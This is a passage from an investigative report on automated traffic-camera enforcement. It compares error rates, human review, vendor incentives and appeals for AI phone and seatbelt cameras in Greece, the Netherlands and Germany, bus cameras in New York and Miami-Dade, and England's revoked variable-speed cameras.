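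The police started issuing digital fines on 30 March, and the eight cameras flagged 13,705 possible offences in the first month, according to Ta Nea. A July 2026 presentation by Greece's Ministry of Citizen Protection, *Οδική Ασφάλεια – Τροχαία Αστυνόμευση* ("Road Safety – Traffic Policing"), describes how a police operator opens the image in an application, judges it, looks up the vehicle in government databases and issues the fine. The presentation mentions only one operator, whereas in Victoria two people have to agree before an image reaches the police.

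### Two very different kinds of rejection

The leaked figures come from one traffic police unit in Attica, the region around Athens. They cover flags sent to the unit between early April and mid-May.

| What happened to the flag | Number (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Not yet reviewed | 7,500 |
| Rejected because it relied on average speed | 3,800 |
| Rejected as a mistaken phone, seatbelt or similar flag | 1,300 |
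| Upheld | 400 |
| Total | 13,000 |

The police upheld 7% of the 5,500 flags they reviewed, which is the source of the 90–95% figure. But three quarters of the rejections were for reasons unrelated to reading the images.

The system calculates average speed by recording when a car passes two points and dividing the distance between them by the time taken. A car that covers a kilometre in 40 seconds has averaged 90 km/h. If the limit is 70 and the clocks are right, the driver must have broken it at some point, so many of the 3,800 drivers probably were speeding. The police rejected these flags because Greek law did not yet allow fines based on average speed. This was predictable, since a government decision reported by Ta Nea in February had approved two average-speed cameras on Syngrou Avenue, a main road into Athens. As in Canberra, the authorities had started looking for an offence before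 the law was in place.

The police upheld 400 of the 1,700 flags that weren't for average speed, or about 24%. That's a much better estimate of how often the image flags were right, although it comes from a single unit over a few weeks. It is well above the 4% of flags that become fines in Queensland and Victoria, but the Greek software isn't necessarily better, since its threshold may be higher.

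Some of the press coverage mixed these categories together. To Vima attributed all 5,100 rejections to errors in interpreting images and driving situations. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* correctly separates the average-speed flags and warns that Greek media had misread the failure rate, but it gives an approval rate of 3%. That is 400 divided by 13,000, which counts 7,500 unreviewed flags as failures.

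### Vapes, black shirts and an empty seat

The officers who spoke to Ta Nea described several kinds of misreading. A vaping device looked like a phone, and a driver scratching his head seemed to be answering a call. Black shirts, reflections, lapels and scarves hid seatbelts. In one case the software flagged a front-seat passenger for not wearing a belt, and the police found that there was no passenger. (Carscoops' headline has the cameras fining empty seats, but the officers described this as something their own investigation had found.)

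Some of these errors are easier for a reviewer to catch than others. A careful reviewer can see that a seat is empty, but may not be able to see a black belt on a black shirt. More care won't help with the belt unless the reviewer has another frame or treats the image as inconclusive.

To Pontiki reported in *Ερωτήματα για την αξιοπιστία των «έξυπνων» καμερών* (2026) that the transport engineer Stavros Konstantinidis argues cameras can establish red-light and speeding offences fairly easily, but that offences inside the car are harder to establish. This sounds right for the image itself, but red-light flags can fail for other reasons. The officers complained that the system flagged cars only a few centimetres over the line and did not account for traffic police waving drivers through.

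### Fines that got past the police

The official announcement covered 2,453 digital fines issued since the end of March. Some came from cameras on buses, so the fines don't correspond exactly to the flags in the leak. According to the text quoted in Zougla's *Μπλε κάμερες τροχαίας*, drivers had filed 420 objections and the police had accepted 52, which is 12.4% of the objections and 2.1% of the fines. To Vima reported that the police had accepted only 2.11% of appeals, about a sixth of the actual rate.

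Of the 52 accepted objections, 17 concerned a mismatch in the recorded time, 12 features that were hard to make out, and 3 vehicles exempt from the seatbelt rules. The police accepted the other 20 for "substantial reasons" such as health incidents, according to To Manifesto's English version of the announcement. So perhaps a dozen of the 52 involved misread images. This is only weak evidence that the police made few such mistakes, because a driver whose belt doesn't show in the photograph will struggle to win an objection.

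The Athens driver from the first section, who faced a €350 fine and a month without his licence, had this problem. He told Star's *Καταγγελία Γα κλήση Από Κάμερα AI* that his black shirt looked grey in the low-resolution photograph and his black belt didn't show. He also disputed the recorded time of 4:07 a.m., because he normally drives past at about 7. He asked for a better image or a different frame, but the police rejected his objection and, he says, gave him no chance to explain. His account doesn't establish whether he was wearing the belt. His complaint about the clock is at least plausible, since the police accepted 17 other objections over the recorded time.

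The lawyer Tryfon Tsoumanis told To Pontiki that filing an objection doesn't automatically free a driver from having to hand in their licence, often within days. A professional driver could lose a month's work over a fine that the police later cancel.

### Later figures and a growing backlog

The Ministry of Citizen Protection's presentation has fuller figures, up to 22 July. By then the AI cameras had produced 58,777 flags. The police had reviewed 34,292 of them and issued 4,418 fines, or 12.9% of the flags they reviewed. With no review, about seven in every eight fines would have been ones that the police themselves thought they shouldn't issue. (For the cameras on buses, which look for vehicles in bus lanes and illegal parking, 67% of reviewed images led to a fine.)

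Drivers had objected to 28% of the AI cameras' fines, and the ministry gives an acceptance rate of 28.1% for objections. If that rate covers every objection filed, the police had cancelled about 350 fines, or nearly 8% of those issued. This is much higher than the 2% announced in May, possibly because many objections were still undecided then.

The cancelled fines don't necessarily mean that the police were careless. Officers rejected nearly 30,000 flags, so if all 350 cancelled fines were mistakes, they wrongly approved only a little over 1% of the incorrect flags. When most flags are incorrect, even that 1% makes up a noticeable share of the fines. As in Western Australia, the number of cancelled fines is only a rough guide to the number of mistakes.

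The ministry also lists reasons for 21,073 rejections and cancellations, across all the cameras.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Emergency or state vehicle, or a traffic officer directing traffic | 38.0% |
| Car slightly over the line | 33.4% |
| Low resolution or night-time image | 22.5% |
| All other reasons | 6.1% |

The first row combines two of the ministry's categories, because the presentation seems to have swapped their explanations. The first two rows account for 71% of the listed rejections, and the ministry could reduce both kinds without improving the software's phone recognition. It is considering a list of exempt vehicles and switching cameras off while an officer directs traffic. It also says the line detection needs recalibrating.

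The table has no category for misread phones or belts, though some may be among the poor images or the "other" reasons. It also leaves out roughly 9,500 reviewed images that didn't lead to a fine. Average-speed flags may explain part of that gap, since the table doesn't list them. The police confirmed only 73 phone offences and 2,222 seatbelt offences in the whole period, but the ministry doesn't say how many phone flags they reviewed, so the share of phone flags that were right is unknown.

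By 22 July, 24,485 of the AI cameras' flags were still waiting for review. If they resemble those already reviewed, they will lead to about 3,200 more fines. The ministry estimates that an officer can process up to 48 offences per shift, so clearing the queue would take around 510 shifts, or somewhat fewer if rejecting a flag is quicker than issuing a fine.

The officers who spoke to Ta Nea warned that this kind of checking couldn't continue with hundreds of cameras. The government is evaluating bids for 1,000 more, the digital governance minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, has said, according to HuffPost Greece. If each produced about 55 flags a day, as the cameras did in the first month, they would produce about 55,000 a day, enough to occupy about 1,150 officers at the ministry's rate of checking. Unless the software produces far fewer bad flags, the government will have to hire many more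 reviewers, leave most flags unread or check them less carefully.

### A Dutch driver scratches his head

In November 2023, a Dutch driver named Tim Hanssen received a €380 fine, plus €9 in administrative costs, for holding a phone on the A2 motorway. He says he was scratching his head. His account, *Tim versus the police algorithm*, is on his company's website and is one of ten reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 860*. Hanssen looked up the photograph with the Dutch fine collection agency. According to a report reproduced by the database, he seems at first glance to be on the phone, but a closer look shows nothing in his hand.

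The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* identifies the camera as the police's Monocam. Monocam's software only proposes offences, and a person is supposed to look at the image before a fine goes out. If an officer reviewed this image, they made the same mistake as the software, even though the image contained the evidence against it. A hand beside an ear looks like a phone call, and a reviewer who already expects to see a phone may not check whether there is one. The database's summary treats the fine as a mistake but doesn't mention any ruling that cancelled it.

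In a later Dutch case, a camera photographed a woman identified only as Floortje as she drove home from having her wisdom teeth out, holding an ice pack to her cheek. She is contesting the resulting €439 fine, according to PhoneArena's *Phone camera confusion leads to a hefty fine for this driver*. This case is harder than the earlier one because the driver really was holding something, which a reviewer would have to identify from a still photograph.

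The Dutch police publish records of individual Monocam sessions. Politie's *Geleidelijst MonoCam* (2024) lists a check on the A2 near Boxtel on 21 February 2024, naming the responsible officer and showing that the camera was switched on at 10:15 and off at 14:45. A driver can use such a record to confirm that a camera was running at the time stated on a fine. It would not have helped Hanssen much, because he needed someone to look again at his hand in the photo.

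### Filming every driver in Germany

Schmuck (2025) explains in *MonoCam* that the western German state of Rhineland-Palatinate tested Monocam in Trier and Mainz in 2022 with equipment borrowed from the Netherlands. Cameras on motorway bridges filmed the inside of passing cars. If the software detected a phone in the driver's hand, it saved the recording and sent it to police in a nearby vehicle, according to Basic Tutorials' *Monocam*.

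An ordinary speed camera photographs a car after detecting that it is speeding. Monocam has to scan drivers to find out whether there is any reason for suspicion, so it collects images of many people who are doing nothing wrong, even if it discards them almost immediately. Better accuracy wouldn't change this, since even a perfect classifier would have to examine everyone.

On 2 March 2023, the local court in Trier ruled that no existing law authorised the police to collect data with Monocam. It found that the data collection interfered with drivers' right to informational self-determination, the German constitutional right to control the use of one's personal data. The Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German lawyers' association, concluded that the authorities couldn't prosecute offences detected this way and that drivers didn't have to pay the fines. Human review couldn't have made the data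 collection lawful, because the interference happened before any officer saw an image.

The state responded by adding a specific legal basis for the cameras to its police act, and it has used Monocam on its motorways since April 2025, according to *KI gegen Handyverstöße*, a statement by ADAC, Germany's largest motoring association. The act applies only in that state, so it doesn't authorise Monocam elsewhere in Germany. ADAC was still calling for legal certainty in January 2026, when a working group at the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, an annual conference on traffic law, discussed the use of Monocam and how to prove the offences it detects.

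## Bus-mounted cameras in New York and Miami

Bus-mounted cameras record where a car is, whereas phone and seatbelt cameras are used to detect something inside it. Whether a car is allowed in a particular spot can depend on facts outside the picture, such as the date when fines start on a route. In New York City and in Miami-Dade County, Florida, drivers received fines because the system didn't account for such facts, even though a city employee or a sheriff's deputy was supposed to check every case.

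### What the camera has to know

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) hired the start-up Hayden AI to put cameras behind its buses' windshields. The software picks out vehicles ahead of the bus and decides whether each has stopped somewhere it shouldn't (Rose, 2025, *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*). Two buses have to observe a car because one passing bus can't measure how long it has been standing there. According to the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement*, drivers get a ticket for standing more than 5 minutes in a bus lane, or more than 2.5 minutes at a bus stop or while double-parked. A city employee reviews each case before the ticket goes out. Fines start at $50 and rise to $250 for repeat offenders.

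Image recognition is only part of the task. The system also has to match the same car across two buses, compare the car's position with a stored map of the lane and the kerb, and check whether enforcement had begun on that route.

In Miami-Dade, the company BusPatrol equips school buses with cameras that switch on when the bus extends its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. The cameras can read number plates up to eight lanes away. Florida law requires traffic in both directions to stop for the arm, except on the far side of a raised median. A camera can therefore correctly detect a car passing an extended arm when the driver has done nothing illegal.

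### New York's 3,800 wrong tickets

In 2024 the city wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two bus routes, the M79 in Manhattan and the Bx35 in the Bronx. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* traces the tickets to two faults. The M79's bus lane is interrupted by stretches where parking is legal, and nobody had programmed the system to leave cars there alone. More than 870 tickets went to legally parked vehicles. The other 3,000 or so went to drivers on routes that were still in a 60-day warning period, when even a real offence should have brought only a warning. (BGR's claim that most of the tickets went to legally parked vehicles is wrong, since on the MTA's figures it was less than a quarter.)

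Hayden's chief growth officer, Charley Territo, told Rose that the problems "had nothing to do with the AI or the technology" and were a configuration issue. He seems right that the software recognised the cars. But the city bought a system for finding illegally parked cars, which depends on the map as much as on the neural network. Testing the network on labelled photographs of vehicles would have missed both faults, no matter how high the required accuracy.

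A reviewer can't tell from a photograph that a route is still in its warning period. Automatically comparing each ticket's date with the route's start date would have stopped almost 80% of the wrong tickets.

Errors in the parking tickets were harder to catch, but at least one was visible in the photograph. NBC New York reports that the picture on Johnatan Cuji's ticket shows his car within the legal parking zone. The city's Department of Transportation declined to explain how its reviewers had missed hundreds of these cases.

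Appeals didn't work well either. George Han, a dermatologist, received about a dozen tickets for parking legally on East 79th Street, three of them in one day. He told Rose that he first fought them in court without much success, and that the letters of apology came after a local television station took up the story. New York's bus-lane law may make such cases harder to win. In the version in Justia's *2021 New York Laws* (2021), a sworn certificate from a city technician who has inspected the images is prima facie evidence, so even a mistaken certificate suffices unless the driver rebuts it.

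The MTA has since said that it reversed all 3,800 tickets, arranged refunds and had the faults corrected.

### Forty thousand violations a day

New York's speed, red-light and bus-lane cameras together issue more than 40,000 violations a day. The Department of Transportation told NBC New York that a person reviews every one, but it wouldn't say how many people do this work.

It's possible to work out what different staffing levels would imply. At 40,000 a day, reviewers approve 280,000 cases a week. If each reviewer spends 35 hours a week looking at images and does nothing else:

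| Full-time reviewers | Average time per case |
|---|---|
| 20 | 9 seconds |
| 67 | 30 seconds |
| 133 | 1 minute |
| 267 | 2 minutes |

The real times must be somewhat shorter, because reviewers also look at the cases they reject. Nine seconds seems too short to watch a video from a moving bus and check where the parking zone begins, though it may be plenty for reading a number plate beside a measured speed.

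We can't infer from these averages how rushed the bus-lane reviewers were. Bus cameras had issued about 530,000 violations since 2019, about what all the city's cameras produce in 13 days, so the department could have given bus cases much more time than average. Extra time wouldn't have helped with the 3,000 warning-period tickets unless the reviewers also had the start dates.

### More routes and more maps

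By July 2026 the programme had grown to 63 routes, and more than 1,900 buses had cameras, according to CBS News' *MTA cracking down on bus lane violators with more camera fines*. By mid-October the MTA listed 76 routes, seven of them as still in their warning period. Each new route needs its own start date and map of the kerb, so the 2024 mistakes could recur on any of them.

The city and the MTA are also preparing to test the cameras on drivers who block bike lanes, as Colon reported in *Finally* (2026). The test will presumably require another layer of the map.

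There is some evidence that the cameras help bus passengers. The MTA told Rose that buses on camera routes were 5% faster and had 20% fewer collisions, and it has since reported speed gains of nearly 30% on some stretches. It has also made the 60-day warning period standard on every route. The MTA can use this period to find mapping errors before they lead to fines, but only if the system is set to issue warnings instead of fines during that time.

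### Fined across a raised median

Miami-Dade's programme started issuing $225 notices in May 2024. BusPatrol sent videos of possible offences to the county police, whose work a newly elected sheriff later took over. If an officer approved a video, BusPatrol mailed a notice to the car's registered owner.

In February 2025, the Miami Herald's *‘Stealing from us’*, a joint investigation with the non-profit newsroom The Tributary, found drivers who had received notices for passing legally on the far side of a raised median. At least 16 of the more than 250 people who answered the newspapers' call for stories had this complaint. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a call, so the number is weak evidence of how common the error was. The individual cases are fairly clear, however. A still from one notice shows Robert Strongarone's car on the opposite side of the median from the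 bus.

Unlike New York's reviewers, Miami-Dade's could see the deciding fact, the median, and needed only to notice it and apply the exception. The exception isn't widely understood, at least among drivers. A federal survey cited by Type Investigations found that fewer than one in five knew what to do when passing a school bus on a four-lane road with a median. The software can't simply ignore oncoming traffic on wide roads either. In Montgomery County, Maryland, which has a similar exception, many of the most heavily ticketed stops are on roads with only a painted median, where passing is illegal.

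A stored map would help here too. Florida requires the vendor to record where each alleged offence happened, so BusPatrol could compare that location with a list of roads with raised medians and send any matches for closer review.

The sheriff's office said its deputies had rejected 27,440 videos. It had issued 120,000 notices by 19 December 2024, so reviewers rejected at most about 19% of what BusPatrol sent them. Reviewers in Queensland and Victoria reject about 96% of their software's flags. We would expect a lower rate for BusPatrol, because a car passing a bus is easier to recognise than a phone in a hand, and the company may have removed the worst flags itself. But we might also see a 19% rate if deputies were approving most videos without checking for medians.

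WLRN's *School bus camera program became a bungled mess in Miami-Dade* (2026) attributes the errors to reviewers being overwhelmed by more than 400 notices a day. The published staffing figures don't fit this explanation very well. The sheriff's office had 25 officers reviewing an average of 50 to 100 videos an hour, according to the Miami Herald's *Miami drivers frustrated by school bus camera program*. If that is the rate for one officer, each video got 36 to 72 seconds. The roughly 147,000 reviews would have taken 1,500 to 2,900 hours over 32 weeks, or about two to four hours a week for each officer. The officers may have had many other duties. Still, a minute should usually be enough to see a raised median, so I would look first at their instructions and how carefully they followed them.

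### Wrong amounts and no hearings

A driver who neither paid nor contested the notice was supposed to receive a uniform traffic citation, which is more serious and can lead to points on a licence. The fine on a citation is $344, but BusPatrol mailed citations that still showed $225. Court records therefore showed that drivers who paid the printed amount owed another $119, and the state received notice to suspend their licences. Many citations also had the wrong number, so court staff couldn't find the case when a driver came in to appeal, according to GovTech's *Miami Sheriff Pulls School Bus Cameras Over 'Significant Errors'* (2025).

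Drivers who contested the original notice fared no better. By the end of January 2025, nine months after the fines began, only five challenges had reached the court system. Nearly 1,000 more arrived two days after reporters asked the sheriff's office about the delay, but the courts still hadn't scheduled any hearings. The sheriff's office blamed the state's electronic filing portal, which gave BusPatrol no way to submit contested cases. The courts said the legislature had assigned them the hearings without funding more judges or hearing officers.

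The Florida Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles' *School Bus and School Zone Camera Summary Report 2025* (2025) has totals for Miami-Dade's notices, which the department treats as preliminary:

| Status of notice | Number |
|---|---|
| Paid | 145,045 |
| Pending | 43,871 |
| Contested | 8,111 |
| Converted to a citation | 5,452 |
| Total issued | 202,479 |

The report records no contested notice as upheld or dismissed, so anyone who judged the programme by its overturn rate, as Western Australia's minister did, would have found a rate of zero.

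Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz put the median cases on hold in March 2025 and suspended the whole programme on 17 April. Eleven days later, a court order voided 5,450 citations, nearly all that the programme had issued. La Nación's *Buenas noticias para los conductores en Miami* reports that some lacked the name or badge number of the officer who had reviewed the video. Nobody told the drivers, and BusPatrol said that it hadn't sent notifications because the government agencies hadn't confirmed that it should, according to the Miami Herald's *Audit*.

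People who had already paid were worse off, much as in Canberra and South Australia. The sheriff's office said it had no legal authority over their payments, which had gone directly to BusPatrol, the Miami Herald reported. Cordero-Stutz suggested they speak to a lawyer.

### What Florida requires of the police

Florida's statute, *School bus infraction detection systems* (Florida Senate, 2025), requires the school district or its vendor to send the video to a law enforcement agency within 30 days. If there was a violation, the agency "or its designee" then has 30 days to send a notice. This is why Cordero-Stutz could stop the programme by withdrawing her deputies.

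The statute sets no minimum time for the review, no limit on wrong approvals and no requirement for a second reviewer. Miami-Dade's agreement with the school board and BusPatrol, attached to Bonzon-Keenan's *Resolution approving the terms and retroactively authorizing the County Mayor to execute* (2024), requires the police to review the information "in good faith" but contains no accuracy standard.

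Districts must report how many notices drivers contest and how many of those are upheld, but they don't have to report how many videos police reject. The state therefore can't routinely see whether a vendor's flags are getting worse or a police force has stopped rejecting them.

Once police approve a video, it creates a rebuttable presumption that the vehicle was used in a violation. Amendments in 2025 moved contested notices from the courts to local hearing officers, who decide on the balance of probabilities. A driver on the far side of a median should win easily under that standard, because the video itself rebuts the presumption. A driver who loses must pay costs on top of the fine, which may discourage people with weaker evidence from contesting a notice.

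### The restart of May 2026

The programme resumed on 4 May 2026 with two weeks of warnings, and fines began again on 18 May. Miami-Dade County Public Schools and BusPatrol (2026) announced that Florida's Division of Administrative Hearings would hear contested cases, by video or in person, and that the sheriff had dismissed all outstanding citations from the earlier period. Drivers now have 60 days instead of 30 to pay, request a hearing or name another driver.

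Each bus also has several cameras, including four on the outside that record offences. In *Controversial Miami-Dade school bus camera ticketing program returns with new safeguards*, BusPatrol's Steve Randazzo told CBS News that they were critical for a clear view of the make, model and number plate. However, plate reading wasn't the problem in the median cases.

The hearings are an improvement because wrongly fined drivers can now contest their fines. To prevent wrong fines, the programme relies on deputies reviewing videos under "new parameters", which the announcement doesn't define. The parameters may well include a check for medians. About a month before the restart, The Florida Trib, the newsroom whose article WLRN republished, asked Randazzo whether BusPatrol had corrected the earlier problems, and he didn't answer.

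By early October the programme had issued more than 27,000 citations, according to Hits 97.3's *More Than 27,000 Miami-Dade Drivers Have Been Caught Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). That total is not evidence for or against the programme's accuracy without the number of rejected videos or the results of hearings. LaGrone (2026) reports in *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks* that drivers who have sued over Florida's school cameras have mostly met dismissals and delays.

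### Does a share of the fines lead to more flags?

BusPatrol installed Miami-Dade's cameras free of charge and took 70% of the fines, a share due to fall to 60% after two years. By September 2025 the programme had brought in $32 million, of which about $9.7 million went to the school district, according to the Miami Herald's *Audit reveals weak vetting of Miami-Dade’s troubled school bus camera program*. The district had no process for verifying the revenue BusPatrol reported.

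Florida bans paying a vendor according to the number of violations detected, but lets the vendor receive "a fixed amount of collected proceeds". BusPatrol's 70% share still gave it $157.50 for every notice that a driver paid, whether or not the driver had broken the law.

BusPatrol reimburses the police for the time they spend on reviews. If an officer costs $75 an hour and reviews 75 videos an hour, each review costs $1. BusPatrol then gains on average from sending any video with more than about a 1-in-158 chance of producing a payment. Adding $5 per video for its own work raises the break-even point to about 4%. That is far below the 91% in the first section's example, so BusPatrol's preferred threshold is much too low unless the police reject most of the bad flags.

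BusPatrol replies that its system captures potential violations, that police have sole discretion over citations, and that every driver can contest a ticket. The first two points have some merit. A low threshold for flagging videos is harmless if reviewers are good, and a public agency might choose one too, as Victoria's flags suggest. Miami-Dade's police were paid for their time whether they approved or dismissed a video, so they had no direct financial reason to approve it. But the right to contest a ticket was of very little use in Miami-Dade before the suspension. According to Type Investigations, the school district's auditors also found that BusPatrol had issued citations after police had voided the charges, although BusPatrol objected to that finding.

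There is some evidence of pressure on reviewers elsewhere. Wayne Coats, the sheriff of Harnett County, North Carolina, told Type Investigations that BusPatrol "was not happy" when his team rejected cases in which stopping would have risked a rear-end collision. In 6 of 15 communities that provided data, reviewers rejected a growing share of flags, which could mean that the flags got worse or the reviewers got stricter.

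Several of the known failures don't look like attempts to make money. Printing $225 instead of $344 reduced the amount collected, and failing to convert more than 40,000 unpaid notices into citations put nearly $10 million at risk. New York made similar mistakes under a different arrangement, in which Hayden had an $83 million contract to install and maintain cameras. The MTA says all revenue from the fines supports its own operations.

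The wrong notices in Miami-Dade can be explained without BusPatrol's share of the fines, and there's no direct evidence that BusPatrol deliberately sent bad flags. The stronger objection is that BusPatrol had little financial reason to fix the median error, since it earned as much from a driver who paid a wrong notice as from a guilty one. A contract could change this by requiring the vendor to refund wrong fines and pay a penalty for each.

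The argument that police make the final decision is also weaker where the police belong to an organisation that receives some of the money. In Duval County, which started fining drivers in May 2026, the school district receives 50% of the proceeds, and school police review the videos. The district didn't answer The Florida Trib's question about how many officers would review them.

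## Speed cameras in England that lost their approval

In November 2026 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, revoked its approval of the cameras that enforced variable speed limits on many English motorways. The cameras had official approval throughout the years in which they wrongly recorded drivers as speeding about 2,650 times. They measure speed and don't classify what a driver is doing, but they are a useful comparison because Britain tests speed cameras much more strictly than the authorities in Australia, Greece or the United States are known to test their AI cameras.

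### What type approval requires

Under section 20 of the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a court can accept a device's record as evidence of certain traffic offences if the government has approved that type of device. The Home Office's *Submission process guidance* (2024) explains how suppliers get this approval. An accredited laboratory tests the finished product, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government research agency, advises on the results, and the Home Office decides whether to approve the device. For an unattended speed camera, the supplier must also describe a second, independent way of measuring speed.

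The main accuracy test consists of 500 speed measurements. The Home Office's *Frequently asked questions* (2024) traces the test to an international recommendation that no reading may exceed the true speed by more than 3 km/h, or 3% at speeds above 100 km/h. Britain's *Speedmeter Handbook* brought its limit close to this one in its fourth edition (2005). The international limit applies only to readings that are too high, and testers discount any result that a trained user would recognise as faulty, so the standard relies on people to catch obvious errors.

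A perfect score on 500 readings doesn't prove that a device never fails. If a share $p$ of its readings were too high, and these errors occurred at random, its chance of passing would be $(1-p)^{500}$:

| Share of readings that are too high | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.2% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 61% |
| 0.02% | 90% |

The test is more informative than this if the errors are systematic, since a badly aligned radar may read too high for every car. But the test can easily miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, and it can't detect a fault in anything other than speed measurement, however many readings are taken.

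### The right speed and the wrong limit

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, used HADECS3X speed cameras supplied by Verra Mobility. A separate system, MIDAS, changes the speed limits automatically as traffic changes, and the cameras have to register each new limit. Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra* reports that HADECS3X needed about 17.33 seconds to do this correctly. If the limit changed and then quickly changed back, the camera could keep using an outdated limit.

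Some delay between a sign changing and the camera applying the new limit is deliberate, because drivers need time to slow down. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* describes a grace period of 10 seconds. When a sign drops from 60 to 40 mph, a camera that still applies 60 for a few seconds does drivers no harm, though some speeders will escape. But when the sign rises from 40 to 50 and the camera still applies 40, it will flag a driver legally doing 47. HeadTopics' *National Highways Missed Ten Warning Signs on Faulty Speed Cameras*, a news summary that is garbled in places, describes such tickets on the M5, for breaking a 40 mph limit when the sign displayed 50.

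In such a case the speed measurement is correct, so a second one would only confirm it. Avon and Somerset Police's *Speed camera certificates* include calibration certificates for the HADECS3X cameras on the M4 and M5, but a driver who checked one would presumably have learned nothing about the fault.

The fault dates from a camera upgrade that began in 2019. *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a December 2025 statement to Parliament by Lightwood, a transport minister, reports about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of some 6 million on the affected cameras. That is about one in 2,260, and not all of the wrong activations led to a penalty. The 154 cameras averaged roughly one error each every three months over four years.

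The risk for a driver who passed seconds after the speed limit changed must have been well above the 0.044% average, because the fault did not affect drivers who passed when the limit had been steady for ten minutes.

### Why checking the record didn't help

National Highways sends its camera evidence to the local police force, which examines it and decides whether to prosecute, according to the government's guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. An officer who opened one of the faulty cases would have seen a real car, a correct speed and a limit that no longer applied. The officer could have caught the error only with a separate record of what the sign had displayed. New York's reviewers had the same difficulty with bus routes that were still in their warning period.

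That separate record came from the dashcam of a driver who had received a notice of intended prosecution. The footage showed a mismatch between the sign and the camera. Tracy Westall, who led the official review, wrote that the problem could have stayed undetected without the footage, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas*. She also noted that the police rely on the integrity of the data they receive.

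The police had little chance of noticing a pattern. The wrong activations were spread across 22 police areas, and the average force received about 30 of them a year among about 68,000 activations in total.

Drivers without a dashcam would have struggled to get the evidence another way. On 16 December 2025, the day Lightwood apologised to Parliament, Britain's information regulator, the ICO, ruled on a request for sign and camera records from a particular place and time on the A1. *National Highways (formerly Highways England Company Limited)* (2025) found that National Highways was entitled to refuse the request under exemptions that protect law enforcement. Nothing indicates that the request concerned a faulty activation. A defendant may be able to obtain such records through a court, but few drivers would try with only a vague memory of a sign.

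### Ten missed opportunities

Avon and Somerset Police alerted National Highways to the M5 case on 25 January 2025. According to HeadTopics, Road Safety Support, an organisation that advises police on enforcement, warned in March that the matter needed to go to police and legal services, but National Highways didn't set up a formal investigation team until August. It told the Department for Transport in September, and in October it told ministers that the problem was national. On 17 October it had the supplier stop sending variable-speed data to the police.

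That was almost nine months after the first warning. At the average rate since 2021, the cameras would have made another 400 to 500 wrong activations in that time.

Westall's review identified ten missed opportunities to act sooner. Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, quotes failings that include "limited use of data and evidence" and "incorrect assumptions about the cause and scale". National Highways apparently treated the early reports as isolated incidents, an understandable first guess for an error this rare. It could have tested that guess by comparing the times of sign changes with the times of camera activations, and it eventually did a similar check nationally.

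(Westall was a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, which oversees National Highways, as the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways NH speeding enforcement issue* discloses. Her findings about National Highways were hardly gentle, but someone from outside would have been better placed to judge the department's own part.)

The government promised refunds to everyone wrongly fined and the removal of any penalty points. The National Police Chiefs' Council also told the affected forces to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault had played a part in them. This ended tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions, although most of those drivers had almost certainly been speeding.

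### Revoked over a fault with no known victim

In December 2025 the government announced that the Home Office had approved a fix for the variable speed cameras. National Highways had also developed a data check meant to prevent wrong prosecutions, according to its *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025). Ten months later the fix still wasn't in place, Ames (2026) complained in *Speed camera go-slow continues*. The affected cameras covered 440 miles, about a tenth of England's motorways and major A roads.

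Further testing found a second possible fault from the same 2019 upgrade. National Highways modelled the circumstances that could trigger it and put their probability at no more than 0.1%, and there was no evidence that the fault had ever affected a driver. On 17 November 2026 the roads minister, Justin Madders, announced that the Home Office had revoked the cameras' approval anyway. He said ministers would not accept "any scenario where there is a hypothetical risk some drivers could be prosecuted incorrectly". According to Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations*, the Home Office had concluded that the problems could not be fixed to its satisfaction in a reasonable time. National Highways is ending its contract with Verra Mobility.

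According to Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*, the decision means that police can no longer use the cameras' evidence to prosecute. Patrols, mobile cameras and number-plate cameras are supposed to be used instead.

Taken literally, Madders' standard would rule out every speed camera, since a device that misreads once in 1,000 times has a 61% chance of passing the 500-reading test. The standard also implies an extreme view of the harms. If one activation in 1,000 were wrong, then by the formula in the first section, refusing to act on an activation would make sense only if a wrong prosecution were about 1,000 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go.

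A better argument for revocation is that type approval lets a court rely on a camera's record without examining how the camera works, so in practice drivers have to find any faults themselves. This is hard to defend once the government knows of a possible fault that neither the driver nor the police could see in the record. Keeping the cameras would have been easier if every case file had included an independent log of the sign.

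### AI cameras fall outside the rule

British police also use cameras that look for phones and missing seatbelts. By September 2025, 19 police force regions were trying out the Heads-Up system made by Acusensus, according to *AI system to capture drivers using mobile phones or not wearing seatbelts* (Huseyin, 2025). Acusensus says the software gives each image a confidence score, a person reviews the flagged images, and a different person checks that decision. In a National Highways trial that ended in March 2025, images that the software scored as probable offences went to a human reviewer and then potentially to the police (*Mobile Phone and Seatbelt Detection Trial (ends March 2025)*).

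In March 2026 the West Midlands tested the cameras for two weeks at one site in Birmingham and one in Wolverhampton. UNIAN's *AI-powered cameras have detected thousands of traffic violators* gives the results:

| Site | Suspected seatbelt offences | Suspected phone offences |
|---|---|---|
| Ladywood, Birmingham | 11,144 | 1,163 |
| Fallings Park, Wolverhampton | 6,081 | 757 |

The total is 19,145 suspected offences, and nobody received a fine. The region's mayor, Richard Parker, called the number of people taking such risks "frankly shocking" and wants the cameras installed permanently. If the figures are unreviewed flags and the software was about as selective as Victoria's, fewer than 800 would have led to fines. If about a quarter were right, as in the Athens figures without average speed, over 4,000 would have. Operators spot-checked 8,024 images for accuracy, and the result of that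 check matters more than the total.

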